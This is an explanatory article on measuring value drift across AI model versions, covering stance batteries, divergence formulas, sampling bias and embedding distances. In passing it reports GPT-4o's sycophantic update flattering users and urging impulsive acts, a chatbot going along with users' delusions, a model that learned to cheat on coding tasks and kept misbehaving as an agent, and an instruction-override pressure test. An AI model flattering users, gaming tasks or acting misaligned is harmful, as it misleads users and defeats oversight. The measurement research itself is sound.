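# Choosing metrics for tracking value drift in AI systems

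## What a drift metric measures, and an example with two updates

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to reply to what people type. After release, developers usually train it further, fine-tune it (train it briefly on a small set of examples for a particular purpose), or replace it with a different model under the same product name. Each of these changes is an *update*. An update meant to improve the model's coding or tone may also change how it answers a question about abortion or handles a request for instructions to make a weapon. *Value drift* is a change, between versions of an AI system, in what it tends to favor, permit or refuse. A *drift metric* is a rule that turns the recorded behavior of two versions into a number that measures how far their values differ.

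The definition of drift includes an overnight replacement and a change for the better, even though the word suggests something slow and unwelcome.

### Why compare versions at all

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed the rollout of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The model's name stayed the same, and the company said little publicly about the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched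 it anyway. The company began to roll the update back on April 28.

OpenAI had both versions to compare, but outsiders often have only a product name, which is a poor guide to whether the model's behavior has changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues reran 14 scenarios from an existing benchmark in which a second model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested ChatGPT-5 through its API, the channel that lets other software query a model. The benchmark's original run, in mid-August 2025, had found roughly ten times as much negative behavior (flattery, escalation, going along with the delusion) as positive behavior (pushing back, pointing the user to help). In early October, under the same API name, the imbalance was about as large in the other direction. GPT-4o, tested on the same two occasions, had barely changed, so a change in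 the testing procedure is an unlikely explanation. Fourteen scenarios give only a rough idea of the size of the reversal, but either run alone would have been misleading because it couldn't have shown that the behavior changed.

The earlier reading has to be taken at the time, though. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that researchers typically cannot go back and see what a commercial chatbot would have answered last month. It argues for systems that ask models the same questions daily or weekly and keep the replies.

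Open models drift too, and they make the comparison easier because anyone can store their files. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed set of trust benchmarks on three successive generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. Neighboring generations differed by much more than a no-drift reference predicted. Yet model cards, the data sheets that accompany a release, tend to repeat the same score across successive versions.

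### Inferring values from behavior

A model's description of its own values is not a reliable way to learn what they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the basic reason to distrust it, which is that an update changes the same parameters that produce the self-description. There is also direct evidence that such descriptions are poor. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with measured rates. The average correlation was +0.04, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to +0.24. But the models' predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own measured behavior just as well,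 at +0.28, so they seem to have been drawing on a general theory of AI assistants. They also predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for the generic agent.

A self-description this generic could stay identical through an update that changed the behavior. Training the model to describe itself better does not easily fix this. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on records of its own behavior, it got better at predicting that narrow behavior, but the fine-tuning also changed the behavior, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before.

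Researchers can instead read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. This requires the model's files, which outside evaluators of a commercial system do not have, so most people who want to track drift have to measure behavior.

Two working definitions connect values to behavior. The first treats values as the stances a model takes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes them as hidden positions that appear in a model's replies when a question calls for a judgment, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A question about the current immigration rate does not call for one. Each reply supports, is neutral on, or opposes a position, and the model's value on a topic is the average share of each stance over many questions and replies.

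The other definition treats values as stable dispositions to act. Kaplan uses "disposition" for tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown, or passing up chances to gain influence. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. It groups 28 propensities into five clusters: values in the narrow sense (such as security, benevolence and self-direction), needs, personality traits, ways of gaining influence, and survival-related tendencies like risk aversion. The dispositional definition is therefore broader, and someone who adopts it has to decide which tendencies to count.

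The values a model expresses can differ from the values it acts on. A model might defend privacy in every discussion but pass a customer's address to a stranger while working as a software agent. Under the first definition, its values would still look fine. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested for gaps of this kind with 4,941 scenarios. They found consistent mismatches between the values that models expressed and the dialogue they then wrote, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. One response is to ask questions that are closer to real decisions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that turns each statement from psychological questionnaires into a realistic scenario, in which a user seeks advice and the model has to recommend one course of action over another.

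Under either definition, behavior is an incomplete guide to a system's values. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) argues that different internal organizations can produce the same output, so approved answers do not establish a durable disposition. Establishing one would require seeing the behavior hold up under disturbance, unfamiliar situations and changed incentives. If two versions behave differently under the same conditions, by more than chance allows, something in the system has changed, but similar behavior shows only that the questions asked did not reveal a change.

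### Four choices inside every metric

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend the social scientists' procedure for AI. The evaluator narrows the broad idea to an explicit definition, builds instruments that fit the definition (labeling guidelines, scoring rules and ways of combining scores), and only then takes measurements. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) reduces the task to a template, which is to measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. A drift metric does this for each of two versions and then needs a rule for comparing the results.

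Defining a drift metric involves four choices: what to ask, what to record from each reply, how to summarize the records, and how to compare two summaries. The fixed set of questions or scenarios that every version answers is called the *battery*. Let *r*(*y*) be what the metric records from a reply *y*, and let *S*(*M*) be the summary of those records over all of version *M*'s replies. The drift from *M* to a later version *M′* is then *d*(*S*(*M*), *S*(*M′*)), where *d* is the comparison rule.

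The procedure of Bhatia and colleagues shows all four. They ask the model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and collect five replies to each question. They record the probabilities that another model, GPT-4o, assigns to "support", "neutral" and "oppose" for each reply, and average these by topic. Then, for each stance, they subtract the averages for an earlier saved copy of the model from those for a later one.

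Making any of these choices differently could produce a different number from the same pair of models. The choice of what to ask includes the conditions under which the model is asked. When Kirgis and colleagues ran their scenarios on GPT-4o through both the API and the ordinary chat window, the chat version pointed users to help 40 times as often. A drift record from the API alone may therefore be a poor guide to the product that people use.

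The choice of what to record can decide the result, even when the models don't change. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values for each of 24 models, one from abstract questions about which value matters more and one from choices in concrete dilemmas. When they made the models pick a side in both, the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. When they let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking, it rose to about 0.7. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas too pushed the correlation to around zero or below for many models, since few decisive choices remained. Kaplan counts a hedged answer as not aligned, together with an openly bad one.

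An average per conversation can hide important differences in when a model does something. Over a whole 20-turn conversation, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the chat window pointed users to help at similar rates. But Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less afterward, while ChatGPT-5 did so more toward the end, when a user in trouble is presumably worse off.

The comparison needs a reference version as well as a formula. Comparing each version with its immediate predecessor shows what the latest update did, but can miss drift that builds up over many small steps in the same direction. Comparing with the original release measures the accumulated change, but makes it harder to tell which update caused it. In experiments, the reference can be a model given different training. Kaplan compares a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with an otherwise identical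 one fine-tuned on correct advice. Since any fine-tuning can change a model somewhat, this comparison helps isolate the effect of the harmful data.

### Sensitivity, specificity and blind spots

A metric's *sensitivity* is how readily it responds when values change. In practice, people state it as the smallest change the metric would reliably detect. *Specificity* is how little the metric changes when something other than values changes, such as the length, politeness or layout of replies. Improving one often worsens the other. A metric that reacts to every difference in wording will miss few changes in values but raise many false alarms. Kaplan calls readings of internal activations "sensitive but not specific" because training a model only on correct advice substantially shifted a reading for power-seeking, although the model's behavior had become no less aligned.

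A *blind spot* is a kind of value change that doesn't affect a given metric. More data can help a metric with low sensitivity detect smaller shifts, but it can't remove a blind spot. For example, a per-conversation average can't detect that offers of help now come too late, however many conversations it covers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that its testers had been picking up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". More users in the A/B test would probably have added more approval, since the users in it liked the agreeable version.

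A drift metric will almost never read exactly zero, even for an unchanged model, because the model's replies are partly random and two batches of answers from the same version will differ by chance. Kaplan sampled each version twice on the same questions and found a typical gap of about 3 percentage points, so a reading of that size from one update would be little evidence of drift.

### An example with two updates

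Suppose someone asks a model 100 times whether privacy or public safety should take priority when they conflict. The model favors privacy 60 times, takes neither side 30 times and favors public safety 10 times. Its developer then makes two alternative updates to the original model, A and B, and asks each updated model the same question 100 times. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Favors privacy | Takes neither side | Favors public safety |
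|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After update A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| After update B | 40 | 30 | 30 |

After each update, 20 fewer replies side with privacy. With A, the total for "neither side" grows by 20, and with B, the total for public safety grows by 20. Chance is unlikely to explain either drop in privacy replies, because with 100 independent replies per version, the standard error of the difference between two privacy shares is about 7 percentage points.

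Either update could be considered the larger drift. B tripled the number of replies on the opposing side, but privacy is still the most common answer, as it was for the original model. After A, the model most often takes no side, which a user who wanted a recommendation would notice.

Part of the disagreement is about what "neither side" means. If it is a halfway point between privacy and safety, a reply that moves there has moved half as far as one that switches sides. If it is a separate kind of behavior, as different from either answer as the two answers are from each other, the two moves are equally long. A rule that discards neutral replies, like the one Mahajan and colleagues use to build their rankings, ignores the category that A enlarged. Even with the question, labels and counts fixed, the comparison rule is still a choice.

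## Divergences between answer distributions

Dividing the counts in the privacy example by 100 turns each row into an *answer distribution*, the share of a model's replies that fall on each option. A *divergence* measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Researchers commonly use four divergences. By one of them, updates A and B are equally large, but by another, B is twice as large as A.

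### From replies to a distribution

The most direct way to get an answer distribution is to ask the same question many times. A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each token at random from probabilities it has computed, so a new conversation can bring a different answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, used this method to test how far six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google go along with a crowd. They asked each multiple-choice question 100 times on its own and 100 times after listing invented participants who all gave the same answer. Each trial was a new chat with the options in random order, and both conditions used the same 100 orders. To measure drift, an evaluator could keep this design but compare the old and new versions of a model instead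 of the two conditions.

If the model has to answer with a single letter, the evaluator can instead look up the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token, which takes one query rather than a hundred. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out that this works only when the answer is a single token, and that not every model exposes the probabilities. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the option with the highest first-token probability was often not the answer the model gave in its written reply. The written answers also changed less when experimenters reordered the options. An update could therefore shift the option probabilities without much change in what users read, so sampling is safer where the budget allows it.

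Sampling is limited too, because many models hardly vary their answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions in the role of invented respondents. For 57% of respondent-question pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Sampling such a model will show either no drift or a complete reversal on most questions, and will miss a growing inclination toward another answer until the answer flips.

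### Four formulas applied to the two updates

Let *pᵢ* be the share of the earlier version's answers that fall on option *i*, and *qᵢ* the later version's share. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

For update A, total variation is ½ (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.20, and for update B it is ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.20. *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026), a study of gender norms among immigrants, describes total variation as the smallest share of responses that would have to change to make the two distributions match. In both updates, 20 replies in 100 changed, and the result does not depend on which answers they moved to.

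The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses ratios:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂ (*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

The ratio is how many times more likely an answer is under *P* than under *Q*, and its logarithm measures the evidence, in bits, that the answer came from *P* and not *Q*. KL is the average of this evidence over the answers that *P* produces. With the original model as *P*, KL is 0.13 bits for update A and 0.19 bits for update B. Swapping the two distributions can change the value, and with the updated model as *P*, the figure for B rises to 0.24 bits.

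If *P* sometimes gives an answer that *Q* never gives, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. Such an answer could only have come from *P*, so it counts as infinite evidence. When *P* is the updated version, this happens whenever the update introduces a new answer, even if only one reply in 100 contains it. Evaluators can add a small *pseudo-count* to every option so that no share is zero, but the result then depends on the pseudo-count. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the original splits 60, 40 and 0 over three options and the update splits 60, 39 and 1. Adding half an answer to each option gives a divergence of 0.009 bits, while adding a thousandth of an answer gives 0.086 bits.

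The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each version with the average of the two, *M* = ½ (*P* + *Q*):

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

JS is always finite because any answer that either version gives has a share above zero in *M*. It is also the same in both directions, and it runs from 0 to 1 bit (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026, *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*). If someone picks one of the two versions by a coin flip and shows an observer a single answer from it, JS is the average amount of information that answer carries about which version gave it. JS is 0.033 bits for A and 0.052 bits for B.

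B scores higher because JS is sensitive to proportional change, and tripling a 10% share is a bigger proportional change than raising a 30% share to 50%. B's score is not higher because its replies moved to the opposing side. If the original model had taken neither side 10 times and favored public safety 30 times, the same two moves would have produced scores of 0.052 for A and 0.033 for B.

Published JSD values are comparable only if they use the same definition and units. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses "JSD" for the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in *nats* (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The value for Update A could therefore be reported as 0.033 (divergence in bits), 0.023 (divergence in nats) or 0.18 (the square root of 0.033).

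Only the *Wasserstein distance* takes the order of the options into account. Let *F*(*k*) be the share of answers on option *k* or any option before it:

W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |*F_P*(*k*) − *F_Q*(*k*)|

With the options ordered privacy, neither side, public safety, the original's running totals are 0.6 and 0.9. After A they are 0.4 and 0.9, so the distance is 0.2. After B they are 0.4 and 0.7, so the distance is 0.4. The formula gives the least total distance answers must move to turn one distribution into the other, and B's result is larger because its answers move two steps instead of one.

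| Divergence from the original | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler (original as *P*) | 0.13 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.033 bits | 0.052 bits |
| Wasserstein, one step per stance | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Counting one step per stance is an assumption. *Regression models for ordinal compositional data* (2026) gives each step its own weight, so an evaluator who considers a move from neutrality to public safety twice as serious as one from privacy to neutrality would get 0.6 for B. If all options are equally far apart, the Wasserstein distance reduces to total variation. Some answers have no place on the scale. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compares models with survey respondents, leaves "Refused" out of the Wasserstein distance and compares refusals separately.

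The choice of formula matters less when there are only two options. In the conformity experiment, nearly every change was between two words, and total variation was within 0.02 of the change in one word's share in 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons.

All four divergences also rise when a model only becomes more consistent. Suppose a third update makes the model favor privacy every time. Its most common answer is unchanged, but the total variation from the original is 0.40, the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.24 bits and the Wasserstein distance 0.5, all larger than for B. Training does tend to make models more consistent. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo-2, at successive stages of training, to produce answers in set proportions, such as 70 to 30. The total variation between the requested and actual proportions was 0.24 for the base model and grew at each of three later stages, to 0.44. An evaluator who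 finds a large divergence should therefore check whether the most common answers have changed.

### Small samples exaggerate drift

The calculations so far treat the observed shares as the model's true ones, which is a serious mistake when there are few answers. A divergence cannot be negative, so chance differences between two batches of answers from the same model can only raise it, rather than cancelling out.

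Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, worked out the size of this bias for banks that monitor credit-risk models. With *K* options, *m* answers from one version and *n* from the other, and no real change, their result implies an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of about

(*K* − 1) / 8 × (1/*m* + 1/*n*) nats.

With three options and 20 answers per version, the expected divergence for an unchanged model is 2/8 × 1/10 = 0.025 nats, about the same as the 0.023 nats for update A. With 100 answers per version, it drops to 0.005 nats. The formula is only a rough guide at 20 answers, because it requires about five expected answers per option and public safety would get two. Total variation would also be above zero for an unchanged model, at roughly 0.16 with 20 answers per version and 0.07 with 100.

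The bias arises because a small sample looks less varied than its source. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains this effect for entropy, the standard measure of variety. Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy of the two batches. Each batch is half the size of the pool, so its entropy is underestimated by more, and the estimated divergence is above zero even when nothing has changed.

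Adding questions makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. A battery of 500 questions with 20 answers each still gives 0.025 nats for an unchanged model, whose true divergence is zero. An evaluator needs more answers per question, or a way to find out what divergence chance alone would produce. For small counts, Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend a *permutation test*, which Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also used. The evaluator pools the answers from both versions, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and computes the divergence, then repeats this thousands of times. If only a few shuffles in a hundred give a divergence as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

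In the privacy example, with 100 answers per version, the measured divergence for an unchanged model would exceed 0.022 bits about one time in 20, so both updates stand out. With 20 answers per version, the threshold is about 0.11 bits, and neither update would stand out. Richter and colleagues give a related rule for telling which of two known distributions a batch of answers came from. By that rule, 132 answers are enough to keep the error rate at or below 5% for A, and 83 are enough for B. A drift tracker generally needs more answers because it also has to estimate the distributions.

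Running the same version twice, as Kaplan did, also shows how much answers differ by chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) applied this idea to chatbots that scored political actions. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from two runs on the same day. That excess is probably more than sampling noise, but an update may not have caused it, because the chatbots could search the web and the news had changed.

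### Tracking stances through training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked value drift during training with 550 questions drawn from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They grouped the prompts by subject, chose 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, removed questions that did not depend on values, and drew 50 per topic at random. For each saved copy of a model, they averaged GPT-4o's labels of its replies by topic to get a *stance distribution*, the shares of replies that support, stay neutral on or oppose a position.

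They then computed two numbers for each stance. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the stance's share over a training phase, and its sign shows whether the share rose or fell. Half the sum of the three absolute magnitudes is the total variation distance between the distributions at the start and end of the phase. *Drift time* is the fraction of the phase that passes before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches. A drift time of 0.1 means the share was already close to its extreme after a tenth of the phase.

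The first experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The two datasets were WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach a model to follow instructions, so the drift was a side effect.

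Bhatia and colleagues next tested preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. They report little or no drift on two standard datasets. That seems too strong for some of their results, since support for climate action rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another, at least as much as privacy lost in updates A and B. Still, most shifts were smaller, and the preferred and rejected replies differed mainly in style. To give the models a difference in stance to learn from, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supports a position and the other opposes it, and marked either side as better. The table shows the effect on the immigration stances of the WildChat-trained Llama-3-3B.

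| Method | Change in support when support is preferred | Change in opposition when opposition is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | +0.15 | +0.02 |

The same data moved the model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the method. PPO includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, which is itself a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and drift grew when the researchers weakened the penalty. But PPO does not always preserve values. Starting from the Alpaca-trained Llama-3-3B, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO did. (The paper prints identical magnitudes for an Alpaca-trained Qwen model, presumably by mistake, so this comparison needs some caution.)

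Labeling also adds error. Gemini 2.5 Pro relabeled 25,000 of the replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 93%, and the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' label probabilities was 0.07. The researchers consider that very small, and much of it may average out within a topic. But it is larger than the divergence for either A or B, so anyone tracking drift over time should label every version with the same model, or relabel the old replies when the labeler changes.

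### Averaging before or after the comparison

Bhatia and colleagues average a model's answers over a topic's 50 questions before comparing versions, which can hide changes on individual questions. Suppose an update cuts a model's support for admitting refugees from 80% of replies to 20%, and raises its support for admitting foreign workers from 20% to 80%, with all other replies opposed. Average support for immigration is 50% before and after, so every divergence between the averages is zero. Calculating the total variation for each question and then averaging gives 0.6.

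*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) computes Jensen-Shannon divergence for each question before averaging, which prevents errors on different questions from canceling. Such canceling occurred in *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compared the judgments of experts and crowd workers about which of two model replies was better. The two groups' majorities picked opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons, yet the resulting rankings of six models were identical. Two versions of a model could differ in the same way.

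Averaging first reduces the small-sample bias because it pools many replies. With five replies per question, the bias formula gives about 0.1 nats for each question of an unchanged model, several times the divergence for A, so a per-question Jensen-Shannon divergence would be mostly noise. An evaluator who can collect 2,750 replies per version could ask 550 questions five times, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and compare topic averages, or ask 27 questions 100 times each and compare question by question. The first plan covers more questions but misses opposite moves within a topic, which the second would catch on its 27 questions.

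### Changes that divergences miss

A divergence does not show which way the answers moved. Update A moved 20 replies from privacy to "neither side", and an update that moved 20 replies the other way would have the same total variation, 0.20. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) therefore reports a signed gap next to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to show whether a model has become more or less prone to the socially desirable answer. Whether a change is bad still depends on what the model ought to answer, and fixing a harmful habit can produce as large a divergence as acquiring it did. Researchers also use divergences to predict whether an update has damaged a model's capabilities, but a divergence alone does not establish that it has.

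A divergence can't detect shifts between kinds of response that fall under the same answer option. Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat examples further and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If a model stopped discussing abortion evenhandedly and began declining to discuss it, its neutral share would stay the same.

Two versions of a model can also give similar answers but differ in how easily those answers change under pressure. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Some copies agreed about equally with both parties throughout training. Others leaned Republican after the first stage until a second stage brought them back to balance. The researchers then told each model to disregard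 earlier instructions and give the answer of the party it agreed with less. This flipped 58% of the relevant answers in the first group and 7% in the second. Measuring the overall balance between the parties without such pressure would not reveal this difference.

Fixed options also leave out reasons. A model that used to defend privacy as a matter of dignity, and now defends it because data leaks cost companies money, still counts as favoring privacy. The change would show only in the text of its replies. Divergences between answers to chat questions can also miss changes in how a model acts. Kaplan cites an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat answers look fine again, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Divergences between its chat answers would have suggested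 that the model had recovered. Detecting the misbehavior would have required a set of agent tasks.

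## Embedding distances between replies

Embedding distances compare the text of replies directly, whereas sorting replies into stances discards everything else in them. They need no stance labels or answer options, so an evaluator can compute them for any battery, including open-ended requests for advice. But wording and format also affect the distance, often more than stance does.

### From replies to vectors

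An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts have vectors that are close together. The embedding model is usually separate from the model being tested and processes only that model's replies. Common embedding models produce a few hundred to a few thousand numbers per text.

The usual way to compare two vectors *u* and *v* is *cosine similarity*:

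cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Cosine distance* is 1 minus the similarity. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2.

Each version gives many replies to a question, so a drift metric also has to compare two sets of vectors. Averaging each set and measuring the distance between the averages takes the least compute, but it can hide a split. Suppose one direction in the embedding space runs from privacy to public safety, and the old version's replies are all at 0. After an update, half the replies are at −1 and half at +1. The average is still 0, so the metric shows no drift, even though the model no longer gives its old answer.

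*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the whole sets. It uses a *kernel*, a function *k* that scores how similar two replies are. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. With *x* and *x′* standing for replies from the old version, and *y* and *y′* for replies from the new one:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x′*) + mean *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

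If nothing has changed, replies are as similar across versions as within them, so the terms cancel and MMD² is zero. In the split example, with the kernel exp(−*distance*²/2), the average similarity is 1 among old replies, 0.57 among new ones and 0.61 across the two sets. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, which reveals the split.

*AgentProv* (2026), which uses MMD to audit companies that sell access to models, explains that with a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With embeddings, this guarantee applies to the vectors but not the texts, because different texts can have the same vector (*Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, 2026). An evaluator also has to choose how quickly the kernel falls off with distance. *Open CDLM* (2026) sets this from the median distance between texts in a separate collection. Its estimate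 of MMD² is unbiased, so it would average zero over pairs of batches from an unchanged model, unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Single estimates still vary by chance, so a permutation test helps here too.

MMD can be very sensitive without being specific to values. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) used it to check whether an API serves the model it advertises, with a kernel that compares replies by their characters instead of their embeddings. The test could detect fine-tuning, but also watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

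### Word overlap in an unchanged model

A simpler alternative is to count shared words. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct words that appear in both replies, divided by the number that appear in either. "Privacy should come first" and "Safety should come first" share three of five words, so they score 0.6. "Privacy should come first" and "I would protect personal data" score 0, although they agree.

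In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured how much this score varies when the model doesn't change. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini through its API and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. The experiment used two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same reply every time.

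| Model and condition | Distinct answers as a share of runs | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, temperature 0 | 24% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini, temperature 0, prompt reworded | 57% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, temperature 0.7 | 99% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 9% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0, prompt reworded | 27% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0.7 | 99% | 0.47 |

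At temperature 0.7, two replies from the same model to the same prompt have a word overlap of about one half, so an overlap of 0.5 between two versions is not evidence of drift. That figure comes from everyday prompts, such as requests for gardening advice and haiku, so a set of prompts about values needs its own baseline. Nicholson calls word overlap a conservative lower bound on drift, but acknowledges that harmless paraphrasing lowers the overlap. The figures at temperature 0.7 suggest that overstating drift is the bigger danger.

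Embeddings and word counts can give opposite results. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how far human and model writing moves over time. The human text moved more in roughly 68% to 80% of matched pairs when measured by embeddings or by cognitive and emotional content, but in only 22% to 26% when measured by word frequencies. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of drift in a composite index.

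### Updates A and B in embedding space

Suppose an embedding model places pro-privacy and pro-safety replies 0.05 apart, because both recommend one side of the same question in similar language. It places neutral replies 0.30 from either, because they hedge and list considerations. These distances are invented. The Wasserstein distance can use them in place of steps on the stance scale:

- Update A moves 20% of replies from privacy to neutral, at a cost of 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.
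- Update B moves 20% of replies from privacy to public safety, at a cost of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

Update B was twice as large as update A on the stance scale (0.4 against 0.2), but here A is six times as large as B. MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the distance between average vectors also rank A higher. If the kernel falls off so fast that only near-identical replies count as similar, MMD is almost equal for the two updates.

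The embedding distances are larger for A than for B because neutral replies are written differently. Someone who wants the model to give recommendations might agree that A is the larger change, but the distances would make B look small even to someone who cares mainly about which side the model takes.

### How close opposite statements lie

Two single sentences with opposite meanings can realistically have an embedding distance of 0.05. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. One embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity to the headline of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models placed the negation closer to the headline, and one scored the two equally.

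The pattern is weaker across a large set of sentence pairs. The embeddings placed sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent closer together than a sentence and its negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated as roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time, and for unrelated pairs, it was closer 99% of the time. The embeddings thus place a negation about as far from the original sentence as a paraphrase that changes some details.

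The same problem occurs with opinions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested this on real statements from online deliberations. GPT-4o wrote two variants of each statement, one that kept the opinion but changed the wording and one that kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion. Across 875 sets, four common embedding models placed the variant with the same opinion closer to the original in only 6% to 48% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In one example, a variant that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a rewording that kept the opinion scored 0.82.

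Part of the explanation is that reversing a statement often means changing one word, while restating it in fresh language changes nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared reversals and restatements that had equal word overlap with the original. The two best embedding models gave the restatement the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. These models therefore encode stance, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The test sets were small, with ten pairs in each condition.

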